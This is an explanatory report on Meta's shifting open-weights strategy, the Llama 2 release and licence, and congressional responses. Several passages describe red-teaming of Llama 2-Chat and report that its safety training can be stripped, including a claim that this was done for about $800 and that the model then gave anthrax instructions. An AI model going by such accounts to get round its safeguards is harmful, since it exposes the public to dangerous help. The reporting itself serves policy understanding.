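Clegg told NPR that Meta was not a charity and that its openness combined principle and self-interest. In *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024), Meta argued that openness was "in our own interests too" because it led to better products and faster innovation. It also acknowledged that keeping a proprietary model closed was sometimes right.

Zuckerberg had given Fridman more specific reasons. He said that openness helped Meta hire leading researchers, who want to publish their work, and that outsiders' improvements saved it money, as they had when it published its data-centre and server designs through the Open Compute Project. He added that Meta kept the main code of WhatsApp and Instagram private because it was too specific to be useful to others. Meta's business also depends on those products.

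In a July 2024 essay on open models, Zuckerberg gave the clearest commercial explanation. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not rely on selling access to its models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. Meta would also gain if free models kept a competitor from controlling a technology that its own products needed.

Meta's competitors had interests too. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told VentureBeat that Microsoft, through OpenAI, was "running scared" of open models, as it had once been of Linux, the free operating system. This was his opinion, and he cited no evidence that Microsoft had influenced the letter.

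An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. Meta's motives matter mainly because they help predict what it will do. If it gives models away because doing so costs it little, it may stop once it starts selling them.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Zuckerberg restated the limit in July 2025, in an essay on what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that the technology would bring new safety risks and that Meta would be careful about what it chose to open-source. By then the Llama models had "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley" (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*), and Meta was hiring a new research team.

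In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a model called Muse Spark and did not release its weights. That summer it began selling access to the model. Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model's weights* that on 10 August Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, along with Muse Glimmer, a family of smaller open models that would run on a laptop.

Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Anyone can download the model, though running it at home would require two top-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. The licence has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training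 because the weights would be public, and that the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's framework for severe risks.

Three days earlier Meta had introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offered access through an API. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI laboratory, had cited security and performance.

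One interpretation is that Meta followed a principle with stated limits. In 2023 Zuckerberg told Fridman that his position would not apply "to every single thing that we would ever do", and he repeated the warning in 2025 before Meta closed anything. On this reading, Meta did roughly what it had said it would in October 2026, when it tested a model against written thresholds, published its weights, and held back a stronger model. This was also much closer to what Blumenthal and Hawley wanted in 2023 than anything Meta did with LLaMA.

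Meta's openness can also be read as a strategy that the company dropped when it no longer benefited from it. Meta gave its models away while it was behind and had nothing to sell, and closed them when it had a product. It reopened one when there was a market for it. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told CNBC in August that there was "insatiable demand" for non-Chinese open models and that Meta could meet it. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) suggests that even people who liked Zuckerberg's argument were wary, since the second half of its title calls him the last person to trust to deliver such AI.

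A commercial motive explains the timing better. If Muse Spark had been too dangerous to release in April, it would be odd for Meta to publish a later version's weights in October, although the extra safety training might account for some of the delay. But it is no longer accurate to say that Meta abandoned open weights. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, described the October release as a reversal, and Meta did give away a model it could have kept selling exclusively.

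Meta's idea of openness has also become looser. In 2023 Clegg defended releasing model weights. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg attacks the "extreme concentration of power" in AI and promises everyone free or affordable access to superintelligence. Meta can provide that through an app while keeping the weights on its own servers, as 新智元 pointed out. OpenAI was already giving the public this kind of free access through ChatGPT when the senators wrote their letter.

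## Llama 2 and the question of the letter's influence

### The release of 18 July 2023

Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 and made it free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) named Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for the model and also offered it through Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face. People no longer had to be researchers to get the weights, but they did have to give Meta their contact details and click to accept a licence.

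*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. Meta released all but the 34-billion-parameter model. Each size came as a base model and as Llama 2-Chat, a version fine-tuned for conversation.

Llama 2 was also better than the leaked model, so Meta had done more than legalise what people already had on their computers. The largest Llama 2 base model scored 68.9% on MMLU, up from 63.4% for the largest LLaMA and close to the 70.0% of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 was far ahead at 86.4%. The smallest model improved most between versions, from 35.1% to 45.3%.

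### The licence and who could enforce it

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. Anyone who passes it on must include a copy of the agreement, so the same terms apply to every copy.

One clause required a company to get separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023. Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Because only that month counted, a start-up that later grew past 700 million users would keep its rights, so in practice the clause affected a handful of existing giants. Fortune (2023) found it an ironic contrast to the altruistic tone of Meta's announcement. Another clause forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Because of restrictions like these, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition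 of open source, disputes Meta's use of the term.

These two clauses protect Meta from competitors and do little for safety. The safety terms are in an acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence. The policy bans spam, fraud, malware, harassment and impersonation, which covers most of the misuse the senators had described. It also bans military uses and requires developers to tell their users about any known dangers.

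Only Meta can enforce the agreement. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model. Meta can also take disputes to the California courts. The agreement gives fraud victims no rights. Police can prosecute fraud whether or not there is a licence.

Meta also has to learn of a violation before it can enforce the licence. It set up an email address for reports, but it cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. The licence therefore works better against an identifiable company with assets than against an anonymous scammer. Its ban on military uses did not stop researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China from later using Llama 2 in their radar-jamming work.

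### What the senators had asked for

The senators had complained that LLaMA would write a scam note that ChatGPT refused to write. Llama 2-Chat was Meta's first Llama model trained to refuse such requests, and Touvron and colleagues described its training in detail.

Annotators first wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, together with the safe answers the model should give. After a few thousand of these examples, they switched to writing a prompt and choosing the better of two answers from the model. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train two reward models to predict which answers people would prefer. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, because the two goals can conflict. Refusing to explain how to make a bomb, for example, is safe but unhelpful. The team then adjusted the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

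The team also added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to harmful prompts, recorded the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. They kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

Touvron and colleagues illustrated the result with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The final version refused. Their tests of truthfulness and toxicity also showed a large change after fine-tuning:

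| Model | Truthful and informative answers (%) | Toxic answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 48.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | 50.2 | 24.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 64.1 | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT | 78.5 | 0.2 |

However, Meta also released the base model, which was slightly more toxic than its predecessor. The team had chosen not to filter toxic text out of the training data, partly so that developers could use the model for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They warned developers to add substantial safety training before putting a base model into a product, but a scammer could ignore the warning. People who have a model's weights can also remove the safety training from a chat version. Meta therefore addressed the senators' complaint for developers who wanted a well-behaved chatbot, but did little to stop people who wanted a harmful one.

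Meta gave the senators much more of what they wanted on documentation. The Llama 2 paper was 77 pages long, and a Responsible Use Guide advised developers on testing and filtering. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had taken part in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. For the smallest chat model, successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. At the lower rate, an attacker would still expect to succeed about once every two and a quarter hours.

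The documentation had gaps. The team tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Human raters in another test, which used about 2,000 hostile prompts, found that Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules about as often as ChatGPT, or less often. Touvron and colleagues cautioned that the content standards behind the ratings were probably biased towards their own model. The Llama 2 paper described its training text only as a new mix from public sources, whereas the first LLaMA paper had listed its sources with percentages.

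The senators had also asked whether Meta had rules for keeping a model private. Meta partly answered this by leaving the 34-billion-parameter model out of the Llama 2 release. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had delayed it because they lacked time to red-team it sufficiently. The delay shows that Meta would hold a model back until it had finished testing, but not that it would withhold one for being too capable, since it released the stronger 70-billion-parameter model on schedule. In its October 2023 response for the UK AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) wrote that not every model was appropriate for an open-source licence but did not say how it would decide.

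Meta rejected the senators' main concern, control over distribution. After the leak, it dropped its vetting of researchers rather than making it stricter or keeping the weights on its own servers. Customers could download Llama 2 or, as Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported, pay a cloud company to run it for them.

### Did the letter shape the release?

The case that the letter influenced Meta rests mostly on timing. In June the senators complained about LLaMA's lack of refusals and sparse documentation, and in July Meta released Llama 2, which refused some requests and came with much more documentation.

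Most of this work began too early for the letter to have caused it. According to the model card, Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so training started before Meta had announced the first LLaMA. Fine-tuning the chat version and red-teaming each took several months, with annotators delivering comparisons for the fine-tuning in weekly batches. Meta could not have fitted all this into the six weeks after the letter.

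Meta also had a commercial reason to do the safety work, since businesses will not offer customers a chatbot that is likely to insult them, regardless of what senators think. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no openly released model was a suitable substitute for products such as ChatGPT, which owed much of their usability and safety to heavy fine-tuning.

The scam email in the paper resembles the senators' own test, in which a supposed son asks for money. Without a record of why the team chose that example, the resemblance is weak evidence that it was a reply to the senators, because fraud is an obvious thing to test.

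The plan to allow commercial use was probably older than the letter as well. By 16 June, The Information had reported that Meta was working on making its next model available for commercial use. It cited one person with direct knowledge and another who had been briefed, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Meta Wants Companies To Make Money Off Its Open-Source AI* (2023). VentureBeat noted that the plan was going ahead despite the letter. Neither account dates Meta's decision, but ten days would be very quick for a large company to change its licensing strategy in response to a letter from Congress and for the news to leak. Zuckerberg had also told stock analysts in April that Meta could use outside developers' improvements in its own products.

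The letter could more easily have affected the parts of the release that take weeks to prepare, such as the acceptable use policy, the Responsible Use Guide and the paper's section on responsible release. Meta could also have decided late to delay the 34-billion-parameter model. An internal message citing the senators would be evidence of the letter's influence, while a draft of the policy, the guide or the paper's section from before 6 June would be evidence against it.

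If political pressure did shape the documents, it could have come from the White House rather than the Senate. On 21 July, three days after the release, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies, including Meta, that covered testing and sharing information about risks. Meta said it had joined because the commitments reflected things it had been building into its products for years. The White House had more power than two senators, and Meta may have prepared its documentation with both in mind.

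Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox, a model that can imitate a person's voice, is weak evidence that the letter influenced the company. Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June, ten days after the letter, and withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Blumenthal had opened his May hearing with a clone of his own voice, so the subcommittee was already concerned about voice cloning. But Microsoft had already withheld a similar model, VALL-E, for the same reason (SiliconANGLE, 2023), so Meta was following an existing practice for voice models. If the letter had made Meta more cautious in general, it should also have affected Llama 2, which Meta released more openly than the original LLaMA.

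Three other pressures explain the open licence better. One was the leak, which had made the old restrictions rather pointless, since hobbyists and criminals could get LLaMA while law-abiding companies could not use it in their products. A commercial licence mainly helped law-abiding users. This does not fully justify releasing a stronger model, but it explains why Meta would see little value in going back to an application form.

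Developers also wanted the model. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA but did not say how many it had approved.

Competition was probably the strongest pressure. A few days before the release, SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to release its AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported, citing the Financial Times, that a commercial version would let Meta compete with OpenAI. OpenAI had become more secretive, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's stated view that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress". The licence also suggests a competitive motive, since a company thinking only about progress would have no reason to exclude its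 largest rivals or to stop people from using Llama 2 to improve other models.

On this evidence, the letter did not cause Meta to build a safer chatbot or to open the weights, and it did not stop the release. It may have made the accompanying documents somewhat longer or more careful.

### The hearing of 25 July

A week after the release, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held another hearing on AI, again without a witness from Meta. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that Blumenthal raised the letter near the end. He said that Meta had released the first LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk". He said the second version had more documentation of its safety work, but that business decisions seemed to have driven Meta's agenda. He did not claim credit for the improvement or mention a reply to the letter. This is mild evidence against the letter's influence,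 since he had reason to claim credit if he thought he deserved it.

The three witnesses were all wary of open releases, for somewhat different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, said someone could cheaply adapt a public model into an internet troll, though training such a model from scratch might cost $100 million. As an immediate remedy, he proposed ending the release of large pretrained models, which he thought governments could achieve because so few companies could make them. He had supported open source throughout his career, and wanted the government to define which systems were too dangerous to release openly.

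Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said the risks of open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that small and medium-sized ones might do more good than harm. But he was worried about the next two or three years, when he expected frontier models to be able to help many more people carry out biological attacks. Like the senators, he pointed out that a company loses control of a model once it releases the weights, and he wanted advocates of open release to work on safeguards that are harder to get around. Amodei had a commercial interest in this argument because Anthropic sells access to closed models, but Meta had still not answered it.

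Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, the company would still be liable, even if a label advised people not to put too much in one place. Meta's acceptable use policy is rather like that label. The licence also disclaims Meta's liability and requires users to cover Meta's costs if someone else brings a claim over their use of the model. Russell's comparison assumes that the product is as dangerous as uranium, which Amodei's testimony did not support for the models of 2023, but his point about liability would still apply to a less dangerous product.

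Hawley was more worried about AI in the hands of "one or two or three corporations", a concern close to Meta's own argument for releasing weights, and he did not discuss open models. Neither he nor Blumenthal explained how to restrict open models without strengthening the companies that keep theirs closed.

### The senators' later proposals

In early September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. They proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and require testing before release. The framework did not set separate rules for open models, so a company that wanted to publish the weights of a sophisticated general-purpose model would have needed a licence like any other developer.

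On 13 September, Zuckerberg attended a closed forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had organised. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of social media companies, told the attendees that his team had removed Llama 2's safeguards for about $800. According to press accounts, he said the model had then given instructions for making anthrax into a weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet.

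Harris's claim about the safeguards is easy to believe, but his claim about anthrax is harder to assess. A language model can produce instructions that sound authoritative but would not work, and the press accounts did not include the model's answer or an expert's opinion of it. At the July hearing, Amodei had said that some steps in making biological weapons require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI tools of the time could supply some of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Harris would have needed to show that Llama 2 supplied knowledge of this kind, rather than information a determined person could find without it. Zuckerberg's reply was reasonable for information that is already public, but it would not apply to a later model that could fill in the missing steps.

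Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subject in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of deployment includes releasing a system outside the developer's custody, which would cover publishing its weights.

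The bill would not have applied to Llama 2, because it covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so by that estimate its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The senators' concern had moved from spam and fraud, which a small model can help with, to much more powerful systems. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
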